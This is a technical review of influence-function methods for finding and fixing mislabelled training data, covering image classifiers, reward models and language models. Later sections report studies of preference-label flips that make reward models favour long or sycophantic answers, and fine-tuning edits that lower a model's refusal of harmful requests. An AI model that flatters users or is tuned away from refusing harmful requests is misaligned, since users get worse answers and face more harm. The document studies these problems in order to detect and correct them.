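At 80% noise, RDIA reduces the loss from 1.60 to about 0.05. The row for 50% shows that this improvement comes from the clean validation set. If half of all labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, the training labels contain no information about the classes, and a loss of 0.694 is what one gets by guessing. RDIA must therefore have learned the difference between a 1 and a 7 entirely from the validation set, which for logistic regression was 30% of the original training data. A model trained on the validation set alone might have done just as well, but Kong and colleagues don't report that comparison.

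RDIA lowers test loss much more when it has more clean validation data. With 40% of the training labels flipped, the test loss was 0.52 without relabelling. RDIA reduced it to 0.34 with 100 validation examples and 0.08 with 1,000. The best competing method, which resamples training examples according to their influence, reached 0.49 with 100 and 0.24 with 1,000.

Deletion may also have contributed to RDIA's results. At 80% noise, about 9,350 labels were wrong, but RDIA relabelled at most 6,589 examples. A loss of 0.04 would be surprising if the other wrong labels, nearly a quarter of the dataset, had stayed in the training data. In the published pseudocode, RDIA drops examples with scores between zero and α, although the main text says it keeps all the examples it doesn't relabel.

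#### Results with clean labels

In the first row of the table, all the labels were already correct. Relabelling 71 images lowered the test loss slightly, but relabelling 530 images more than tripled it. The right threshold depends on how many labels are wrong, which users usually don't know. Kong and colleagues chose the threshold by testing on the validation set.

They also compared relabelling with discarding on clean data. The lowest loss in each row is in bold.

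| Data and model | No change | Discard harmful examples | Resample by influence | RDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s, logistic regression | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0238 | **0.0207** |
| Cats and dogs, logistic regression | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.585 | **0.581** |
| All ten digits, LeNet | 0.0283 | 0.0256 | 0.0261 | **0.0251** |
| All ten digits, larger network | 0.0322 | 0.0289 | 0.0302 | **0.0281** |
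| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1.164 | 1.172 | **1.153** | 1.263 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.791 | **0.605** |

Most of the gains over discarding are small. On CIFAR-10, RDIA made one network, LeNet, worse and the other much better. Kong and colleagues attribute the worse result to LeNet being too simple for these photographs, so that its influence scores pick the wrong examples. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how relabelling clean data could improve the larger network so much. The softer labels may have made that network's probabilities less extreme, which can lower the cross-entropy loss without producing more correct answers. These experiments measured only the loss.

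Computing influences for the large networks was also slow, taking seven to nine hours on CIFAR-10. With flipped labels, the estimates weren't accurate enough to remove most of the noise. Kong and colleagues therefore built a variant that selects examples by their training loss in each batch, which takes less than a second, and trains directly on the "not class m" loss.

This variant gives the best evidence that relabelling can beat deletion in neural networks. A competing method also trains on the low-loss examples but ignores the others. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, ignoring the high-loss examples gave an accuracy of 78.9%, and relabelling them gave 82.9%. On MNIST with 80% flipped, the figures were 76.0% and 87.9%. The relabelling only rules out one class, so it does less harm than choosing a wrong replacement. The variant doesn't use influence estimates, so none of this gain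 comes from them.

### Correcting the model without retraining

Once we know which labels are wrong, we can correct the model by applying the estimated parameter change. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) does this for any set of changed examples. For labels, its second-order update sums the relabelling influence on the parameters over those examples and adds the result to the trained parameters. Its first-order update replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant τ. This update needs only the gradients of the changed examples, so it is much faster and works without the rest of the training data, but a suitable τ has to be found by trial.

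For strongly convex losses, Warnecke and colleagues can certify that the updated model is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. They add random noise to the training objective to hide the remaining difference. However, their stated error bound covers changed input features, and their experiments with certified models change only features.

Their measure of error also works for label changes. The gradient of the corrected training loss is zero at the retrained parameters, so its norm at the updated parameters indicates how much error is left. If the average loss is convex and has an L2 penalty λ, the distance between the updated and retrained parameters is at most this norm divided by λ. Computing this bound takes one pass through the data.

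To test corrections of label errors, they trained a convolutional network with 1.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10 after swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks. The swaps lowered its accuracy by about 10% on average, from 87% with clean labels. They then applied the corrections in batches of 512 labels, updating only the last, fully connected layers. The first-order and second-order updates both restored nearly all of the lost accuracy when 2,500 labels were wrong, but neither did when 10,000 were. The first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 21 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes.

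Ordinary fine-tuning for one epoch on the corrected labels worked about as well as the influence updates and also took about 10 seconds, so the inverse Hessian gave no clear advantage in this experiment. In another experiment, Warnecke and colleagues planted a telephone number in the training text of a small language model, which memorised it. They then replaced the digits with other text. In a language model, the next character is the label, so this replacement changes both labels and inputs. Fine-tuning left the number easy to extract, but both influence updates removed it.

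Anyone using such corrections should first check that the labels have changed. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) examined public code for a method that shifts training images and labels in directions given by influence estimates. The code stored labels as 32-bit numbers, which can't register a change much smaller than one ten-millionth in a label of 1. The label shifts were so small that rounding removed them, and the network trained on the original labels. The code also calculated the image shifts for cropped and rescaled images but applied them to the raw ones. Wu and colleagues fixed the image part and tested whether the method could make a network forget randomly chosen examples. In all three CIFAR-10 runs, simpler methods came closer to the result of exact retraining. The paper didn't test a version in which the labels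 changed.

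## Do other methods find wrong labels better?

Relabelling influence suits tracing one wrong prediction back to the training labels that caused it. Tracing needs a test example, because a label that matters for one prediction may be irrelevant to another. Most other methods are better suited to cleaning a whole dataset, which means finding every wrong label. Some of those labels haven't caused a visible mistake yet, so there may be no test example to start from. These methods give each training example a single score, and an inspector checks the examples in ranked order.

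Researchers usually test such a ranking by deliberately mislabeling some examples and measuring how well the ranking separates the wrong labels from the right ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Loss, gradient norm and self-influence

The simplest score is the training loss. A label that contradicts the rest of the data should be hard to fit, so its loss should be high. Another score is the gradient norm, the length of the example's loss gradient, which measures how much a gradient step on that example would still change the parameters.

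Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if that example were deleted. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". A model trained without the photograph would probably call it a dog, so the loss on the label "cat" would rise. Removing a correctly labelled dog changes little, because the model can still learn from many other dogs. The paper contrasts self-influence with scores that, like RDIA's, measure an example's effect on a clean validation set.

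For linear and logistic regression, self-influence has a simple form:

self-influence = (1/n)·∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ = residual² × (1/n)·xᵀH⁻¹x.

The last factor is the label-perturbation influence of an example's label on the model's prediction or logit for that example. In linear regression, this influence is the leverage. The three-point problem shows why the factor helps.

| Input | Label | Loss | Leverage | Self-influence |
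|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 6 (should be 3) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A ranking by loss starts with the correct label at input 2, as before, while self-influence puts the faulty label first.

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on spam in 2017. They trained a logistic regression on the word counts of 4,147 emails after flipping a random 10% of the labels. They simulated an inspector who checks emails in order of their score and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, ranking by self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ranking by training loss or checking at random. Word counts probably favour self-influence, because an email full of rare words has high leverage, so the model can fit its wrong label closely and a ranking by loss can miss it.

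Zhu and Cangelosi applied self-influence to the original MNIST labels, without planting any errors. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. This ranking is useful for someone checking labels, but an ambiguous image can still have the right label, so fewer than 16 may be real label errors.

### Following an example through training

TracIn uses the history of training instead of the final model alone. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan, 2020) starts with an idealized version, which defines a training example's influence on a test example as the total reduction in the test example's loss over the steps that use the training example. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

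Tracking every step is impractical, so they approximate the sum with saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i·∇ℓ(z; θ_i)ᵀ∇ℓ(z′; θ_i).

Here z is the training example, z′ is the test example, θ_i are the parameters at checkpoint i and η_i is the learning rate. The formula needs no Hessian. To look for wrong labels, one sets z′ = z, which makes the score a weighted sum of the training example's squared gradient norms.

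In a test of TracIn on CIFAR-10, 10% of the labels were changed to the wrong class to which a network trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. Such errors look more like human mistakes than random flips do. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for self-influence computed with the inverse Hessian of the last layer.

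The network reached a training accuracy of 99.6%, so by the end it had fitted nearly all its wrong labels. TracIn also used earlier checkpoints, when many of those labels probably still had large gradients. This can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn also did better on MNIST, where a training accuracy of 89.94% suggests that the network had fitted hardly any of its wrong labels. The influence scores were noisy in that experiment, which may have made them less accurate at finding wrong labels.

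f-INE, the method that Panda and colleagues designed to cope with training randomness, also follows an example through training. After each epoch, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the training example and one that doesn't. Training therefore produces two sets of similarities. The score measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two sets apart. A second model, trained alongside the first, helps to remove trends that would distort the comparison.

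To evaluate f-INE, researchers mislabelled 20% of MNIST at random and ranked the images by self-influence. On average, f-INE found 3.83% more of the wrong labels than influence functions did, 13.85% more than TRAK, a method that compresses gradients with a random projection, and only 0.05% more than TracIn. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, f-INE was again about level with TracIn, but its lead over influence functions grew to 14.04%. For finding wrong labels, following the training process seems to matter much more than f-INE's statistical test, which mainly made scores steadier across runs.

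The choice of layers also matters. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, corrupted 10% of the labels on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a simplified TracIn that compares gradients without summing over checkpoints. Its self-influence had an AUC of 0.54 for an 18-layer convolutional network, barely better than guessing, and 0.71 for a vision transformer. Learning a separate weight for each group of parameters, without information about which labels were wrong, raised these AUCs to 0.61 and 0.84. For the transformer, the weights eliminated TRAK's original advantage over TracIn.

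### Predictions from models that never saw the label

*Confident learning* addresses the problem of fitted labels by scoring each label with a model that didn't train on that example. For example, one can split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction. A low probability for the existing label suggests a mistake. The method also uses these probabilities to estimate how often examples of each true class carry each observed label, and from that the total number of errors. *Confident Learning* (2019) used this method to identify label problems already present in ImageNet, Amazon Reviews and MNIST.

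A model can't have memorised a label it never saw, but it can still learn a mistake that annotators make consistently, because the same mistake appears in the three parts of the data it was trained on.

### When the network has fitted its wrong labels

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues compared most of these methods. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, the vision transformer ViT-S and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs. By the end, the networks predicted 99–100% of their wrong labels. The table shows the AUC on two datasets. The first two columns of results use CIFAR-10 with the noisiest available set of human labels, 40% of which are wrong. The last column uses CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after the researchers had moved 40% of each class's labels to a similar class.

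| Score | Human labels, ViT-S | Human labels, ConvNeXt-T | Similar classes confused, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.757 | 0.741 | 0.590 |
| Gradient norm | 0.748 | 0.735 | 0.584 |
| Self-influence | 0.747 | 0.733 | 0.584 |
| TracIn with five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.709 |
| Confident learning | 0.967 | not reported | 0.691 |
| Label-swap audit | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.935 |

The top three scores fail together because they all depend on the residual. Suppose a network with two classes gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1. The residual has size 0.9 and the loss is 2.3. Once the network has fitted the label and gives it a probability of 0.999, the residual and the loss are both about 0.001. The gradient norm shrinks in proportion to the residual, and self-influence contains the square of the residual, which falls from 0.81 to 0.000001. Right labels have tiny residuals too.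 An AUC of about 0.75 means that wrong labels usually still have slightly larger ones, but the difference is too small to rely on.

The self-influence in this comparison is TracIn with a single checkpoint, so it leaves out the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Including it would change the scores but wouldn't remove the residual from either gradient.

### The label-swap audit

The audit that Li and colleagues propose compares the pattern of an example's gradient under two different labels and ignores its size. It works as follows:

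1. Compute the example's loss gradient under its current label, for selected weights in the last four blocks of the network. Take absolute values and divide by their sum. The result, which they call the gradient allocation q, shows where in the network the example would cause changes.
2. Average the allocations of all examples with the same label. This gives one mean μ_c for each class c.
3. Measure how well the allocation fits its label y with the margin m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − max_{c≠y} cos(q(y), μ_c).
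4. Find the other class whose mean is closest, and recompute the gradient as if the example had that label.
5. Flag the example if the margin under the new label is larger than under the old one.

A label's gradient shrinks as the model fits it, but dividing by the sum removes this effect. The result then depends on the image's content and its label. If a cat image is labelled "dog", its gradient combines the model's internal activity for a cat with the error signal for a dog, so it resembles neither class. Relabelling the image "cat" makes the activity and the error signal match again.

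The shrinking gradient explains why the division helps, but not why the absolute values matter just as much. On the human labels, using signed gradients instead of absolute values, with the same division, lowered the AUC for ViT-S from 0.965 to 0.765. Keeping the absolute values but leaving out the division lowered it to 0.784.

The choice of layers also made a large difference. Across 11 noisy settings, the mean AUC was 0.958 with the last four blocks, 0.932 with the last block alone, and 0.654 with only the final classification layer. Many influence calculations use only that final layer to save computation, but fitting may have erased most of the signal there.

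The rule in step 5 needs no threshold. With the fully trained ViT-S, it flagged 72% of the wrong human labels in CIFAR-10, and 97% of its flags were correct. Checking where the network's prediction disagreed with the label would have found only 1% of the wrong labels. Because the rule misses some wrong labels, the audit underestimates the noise. It flagged 29% of the examples, when 39% were wrong.

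Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%. Removing the same number of high-loss examples gave 81.0%, and removing random ones gave 73.0%. The audit also outputs a suggested label for every flagged example. Across the datasets with known true classes, the suggested replacement for a wrong label was correct in 39–93% of cases, with a median of 73%. The retraining experiments only removed examples, so they don't show whether using the suggested labels would work better.

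Confident learning found wrong labels about as well as the audit did. Its mean AUC over the 11 settings was 0.969, against 0.958 for the audit, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Retraining after either kind of cleaning gave almost the same average accuracy. The audit's flags were more precise, at 94% compared with 85%. Its advantage was largest when similar classes were confused, probably because the models that confident learning trains had learned the same confusion from the rest of the data.

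Confident learning takes about 10 times as long as the audit to check the whole dataset. Its four extra trainings take 23 minutes and produce scores for all 50,000 images, while auditing all of them takes 146 seconds. Li and colleagues put the ratio at about 100 because they compare the 23 minutes with the 14 seconds needed to audit only 5,000 images.

The results on text were much weaker. Over nine combinations of language model and dataset, the audit's mean AUC was 0.723, well above the 0.53–0.58 of the other scores that use only the final model but below TracIn's 0.760.

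### Stopping early

A simpler method in the same experiments uses the plain training loss after two epochs, before the networks have fitted many wrong labels. It found wrong labels better than the audit of the final model in seven of the eight settings for which the researchers report both. On the human labels, its AUC was 0.980 for ViT-S and 0.981 for ConvNeXt-T. At the reported speed, training ViT-S for two epochs takes about a minute and a half.

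The audit is meant for people who receive a finished model without its checkpoints. But it also requires the training examples and labels, so many of them could instead fine-tune a pretrained network briefly and rank the examples by loss. It is hard to know when to stop training. On photographs of 101 kinds of food, the networks predicted fewer than half of their training labels after two epochs, and the audit flagged many correct labels that the networks hadn't learned yet.

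Jung and colleagues found a similar decline with self-influence, although they were looking for unusual examples in biased data, such as a seagull in a desert, rather than wrong labels. The ranking became less precise the longer they trained, so they computed self-influence after five epochs.

### Would label-perturbation influence keep its signal?

Label-perturbation influence has no residual, so fitting a wrong label doesn't make it vanish in the same way. For a change from class a to class b, relabelling influence uses the vector −∇(s_b − s_a), and the audit uses almost the same one. Once the network's probability for label a is close to 1, the gradient under a is close to zero and the gradient under b is close to −∇(s_b − s_a). The audit then discards the vector's size and signs and compares it with the class means, while relabelling influence multiplies it by H⁻¹ and the test gradient.

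A score can stay large without separating wrong labels from right ones. When there is no test example, the obvious score to try is a label's influence on its own logit, which is self-influence without the squared residual. In logistic regression, this score doesn't depend on the label, so its AUC for randomly flipped labels should be about 0.5. In a deep network, fitting a wrong label also changes the gradients of the logits, which might affect the score, but the formula gives no reason to expect this effect to identify wrong labels reliably.

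Relabelling influence is more promising for finding wrong labels when there are test examples with known answers. Its sign then shows whether a new label would move the test predictions towards the right answers. The network hasn't trained on the test examples, so the ones it gets wrong still have large loss gradients. Relabelling influence could therefore remain useful after the network has fitted the wrong labels, when their deletion influence has faded.

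However, damping can dominate once a network has fitted its labels, and the estimate then becomes a product of signed gradients. The drop to 0.765 with signed gradients suggests that such products may miss much of what the audit detects, although the audit compares gradients with class means rather than with test examples.

None of the comparisons above included label-perturbation influence. The nearest experiment is by Adebayo and colleagues, but their logistic regression couldn't memorise its wrong labels, so it doesn't settle the question. A direct test would take fairly little work. One could take the networks saved after 2 and 40 epochs, choose some misclassified test images with verified labels, and compare how much the AUC falls from the earlier network to the later one for relabelling influence and for deletion influence.

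### What each method needs

All these methods use the training examples and their current labels. The table shows what else they need to find wrong labels.

| Method | Final model | Checkpoints | Further training | Clean labels | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, gradient norm or self-influence | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Training loss after a few epochs | no | one early checkpoint | a short run if there is no checkpoint | no | no |
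| TracIn | no | several | no | no | no |
| f-INE | no | throughout training | a second model | no | no |
| Confident learning | no | no | several models | no | no |
| Label-swap audit | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Deletion influence on a validation set | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Relabelling influence on one prediction | yes | no | no | the test example's label | yes |

The evidence favours an early checkpoint, confident learning or the audit for cleaning a dataset, over any influence score from a fully trained network. None of these three shows which wrong labels caused a particular error. TracIn and f-INE can, given a test example, but they estimate the effect of training on an example rather than of changing its label.

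An inspector could also combine the two tasks by first flagging suspicious labels with the audit or confident learning, then using relabelling influence to rank only the flagged ones by their effect on the wrong prediction. This would remove most of the influential but correct labels from the top of the list. But it would miss any responsible label that the detector hadn't flagged, and the audit missed 28% of the wrong human labels for CIFAR-10.

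## How does it apply to preference labels and language models?

Chatbot developers train on preference labels. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, so the label records a comparison rather than a class or a quantity. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, learns from these labels to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well, so a bias in the preference labels can end up in the chatbot's behaviour.

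### Swapping a preference flips a label

Let Δ be the reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. The label c is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if the rater preferred the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the first answer wins with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The training loss is then

ℓ = log(1 + exp(Δ)) − c·Δ,

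which is binary cross-entropy with Δ as the logit. Its gradient is (p − c)∇Δ, and its mixed second derivative is −∇Δ. Changing c from 0 to 1 therefore changes a test quantity f by an estimated

(1/n)·∇fᵀH⁻¹∇Δ,

and the opposite swap has the opposite effect. The label can also be soft, such as 0.5 for a tie.

Anything the two answers share cancels out of ∇Δ, so the label on a pair of nearly identical answers has almost no influence. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the preferences unchanged, so H needs a penalty or damping, as it does for softmax.

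If the score is linear in the trained parameters, the reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The estimated effect of a swap is then exactly one Newton step, as it was for reversed votes in language model rankings. For example, suppose every comparison is between a long answer and a short one, and the model's only parameter is the extra reward for length. With ten comparisons, this is the ten-label model from earlier. If raters preferred the long answer in six of them, swapping one of those preferences and retraining reduces the reward for length to zero, and the estimate overshoots this change by 3%.

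Papers usually write the loss in terms of the winner's score minus the loser's. The order of the answers then encodes the label, which leaves no label variable to differentiate with respect to, so it helps to rewrite the loss in terms of Δ and c first.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot itself on the comparisons. In place of Δ, it uses

z = β·[log π(first)/π_ref(first) − log π(second)/π_ref(second)],

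where π is the probability that the chatbot gives to an answer, π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. The reference model doesn't depend on θ, so the mixed second derivative is −∇z = −β·∇[log π(first) − log π(second)].

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this identity in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* for log-linear chatbots, in which each answer's score is linear in the parameters. In these models, swapping a pair shifts its gradient by the same vector whatever the parameter values, so they can compute the size of the shift before training. In a deep network, the shift changes as the weights change.

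Influence estimates are harder to apply to reward models and DPO because both start from a pretrained network. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on the optimiser and on what the network learned in pretraining, and the influence formula doesn't account for either.

### Detecting biased raters

Raters often disagree about which answer is better, so a preference label can be doubtful without being clearly wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy preferences in public datasets regardless of the source of the annotations, and warns that reward models memorise the errors. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating quality as a property of the data alone. Influence scores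 avoid that mistake because they also depend on the model and the chosen test quantity.

The most detailed test of influence on preference data is by Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. In one experiment they introduced a length bias by swapping 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as preferred. In another they swapped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered the user or agreed with them more.

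To find the swapped labels, they ranked the comparisons by how much each one raised the loss on a validation set. The validation set for length was a "Concise" set of 2,629 comparisons in which raters had preferred the shorter answer. The one for sycophancy had 171 comparisons in which the less sycophantic answer was preferred.

The influence ranking had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The best of four other scores, the reward model's lack of confidence in the recorded preference, reached 0.62 and 0.59. Influence also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly, but both date from 2024 and current models are much stronger.

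The length experiment lacks a simpler baseline, which is to flag every comparison that the longer answer won. This rule would catch all the swapped labels, because they all favour the longer answer. The paper's figures on how often longer answers win imply an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 for the rule, which is better than any of the four scores other than influence. Influence did better than the rule, so it detected more than length.

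The choice of validation set matters greatly. When Min and colleagues used comparisons won by the longer answer, the AUC for length fell to 0.20, so the ranking was almost reversed. When they used concise answers from a different dataset, it was 0.62. About 50 suitable comparisons were enough for good detection, so it is practical to ask an expert for them.

Their score is deletion influence, since it measures the effect of changing a comparison's weight, not its label. Like RDIA's scores, it identifies the swaps that should help but doesn't rank them by relabelling influence. Ranking them that way would require dividing each score by the residual, which here is the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer.

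Min and colleagues then swapped the highest-scoring labels and retrained. The table shows how often the retrained models agreed with the raters in the length experiment. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of comparisons.

| Training labels | Raters preferred the shorter answer | Raters preferred the longer answer | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
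| 492 labels swapped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 984 labels swapped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 1,476 labels swapped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Swapping labels made the model favour shorter answers, as intended, but it didn't clearly make the model better at predicting preferences. Even with the original labels, the model chose the shorter answer about 58% of the time, whether or not the raters had preferred it, so either it had learned almost nothing about quality or the published figures contain an error. The first column also overstates the benefit, because the same comparisons were used to choose which labels to swap and to measure the result. In the sycophancy experiment, overall agreement rose from 64% to 70%, a gain of only 19 correct answers out of 321.

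A check of the dataset's original labels gives better evidence. Four annotators, who didn't know the recorded preferences, judged the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones. For length, they disagreed with 47 of the high-scoring labels and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 and 33. Influence scores can therefore be used to find doubtful preferences that nobody planted, although about a third of the high-scoring labels were right.

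Influence scores can also help correct a rater's habits instead of individual labels. Min and colleagues simulated a rater, Bob, who gave the wrong weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and an expert, Alice, who labelled only 432 comparisons. They split Bob's 8,218 labels into a more harmful half and a less harmful half, then fitted new weights that separated the two. Bob had agreed with Alice on about 73% of labels, and the new weights raised this by 15.8%. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

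Deleting harmful comparisons has had less success. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

### Tokens as labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each one from those before it. Each token is therefore a label, but it is also part of the input for every later prediction in the same text.

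Suppose that a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney. It has about half a million people." Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" changes the label for the word after "is". It also changes the context in which the model learns to predict "half a million". If token t changes from a to b, the difference between the text's loss gradients is

−∇(s_b − s_a) + Σ_{u>t} [∇ℓ_u(edited text) − ∇ℓ_u(original text)],

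where s_a and s_b are the logits of the two tokens at position t and ℓ_u is the loss on token u. The first term is the usual softmax relabelling. The second is the effect of a changed input, and it disappears only for the last token of a text.

The two terms also need different amounts of computation. One forward-mode pass over the original text gives the first term for every possible replacement at every position. The second term requires a separate pass for each edited text. Changing the target at position t but keeping the old token as input for later predictions avoids the second term. This changes only the label, whereas correcting a document also changes the input for later predictions.

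*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* separated a token's role as an input from its role as a label in 2023. To erase a token as a label, the researchers dropped its term from the loss, which is deletion influence for a single prediction. They found no satisfying way to erase a token as an input, so they set its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, to zero. In a passage explaining that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, "water" had the most influence as an input and "hydrogen" as a label.

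Most of their token-level results use a simpler method, which splits the text's gradient by position. The gradient at one position depends on the tokens before and after it, so a full stop can score highly if the network gathers information there. They also found the signs of individual tokens' scores hard to interpret. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a different definition of per-token influence, which needs no Hessian and gives the signs a clear meaning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks per-token influence as a 14-million-parameter model trains, and groups tokens by roles such as ending a word or repeating an earlier pattern.

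*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* scores each training token by how much its log-probability differs between two updated models. The tokens before it stay the same, so the score reflects only its role as a label. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) studies tokens as inputs by measuring how replacing prompt tokens changes the gradients of the response tokens. Because attention makes each token's effect depend on its neighbours, the paper also tests whether the effects of single replacements sum to the effect of making them together. Neither method estimates the effect of changing the label at one position to a different token.

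### What retraining has confirmed

Many studies of language models don't try to predict the results of retraining. For example, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight.

Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain, after removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy on facts that the training text had supported fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, which suggests that a single token label rarely matters much. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one half and 19% mentioned both. Correcting the most influential sentence would therefore often leave the false statement itself unchanged.

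The closest experiment to relabelling is in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which changes whole responses in fine-tuning data. The researchers ranked examples by their influence on a behaviour, selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, and retrained with the data in the same order. They tested whether four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer unanswerable questions. Replacing the selected responses shifted this behaviour in the intended direction, and did so more than replacing random ones. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

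They saw the same pattern when they tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. The table gives its safety score on HarmBench, a set of such requests. The score was 0.841 without any change.

| Change | Examples ranked most helpful to refusal | Examples ranked most harmful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace refusals and other responses with compliant ones | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
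| Delete the examples | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |

The small residuals of responses that the model already fits probably explain much of this contrast.

The researchers also recomputed the influence scores with the new responses in place of the old ones. Apart from the factor 1/n, the difference between the two scores is the relabelling influence of the whole response. For responses rewritten to decline unanswerable questions, this influence was positive, which matches the direction of the change after retraining. They didn't compare its size with that of the change.

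Retraining after editing individual words is also possible at this scale. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) repeated part of the training of Olmo-3-7B on 10 billion tokens, with the seed and data order fixed, and in one version replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" throughout. This is a true retraining counterfactual for edited tokens, but the edit changes every occurrence at once, as both label and input, and the experiment didn't test influence estimates.

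None of these experiments compares the predicted effect of swapping one preference or changing one token with the result of retraining. Preferences would be easier to test first, because swapping one changes the label but not the text.
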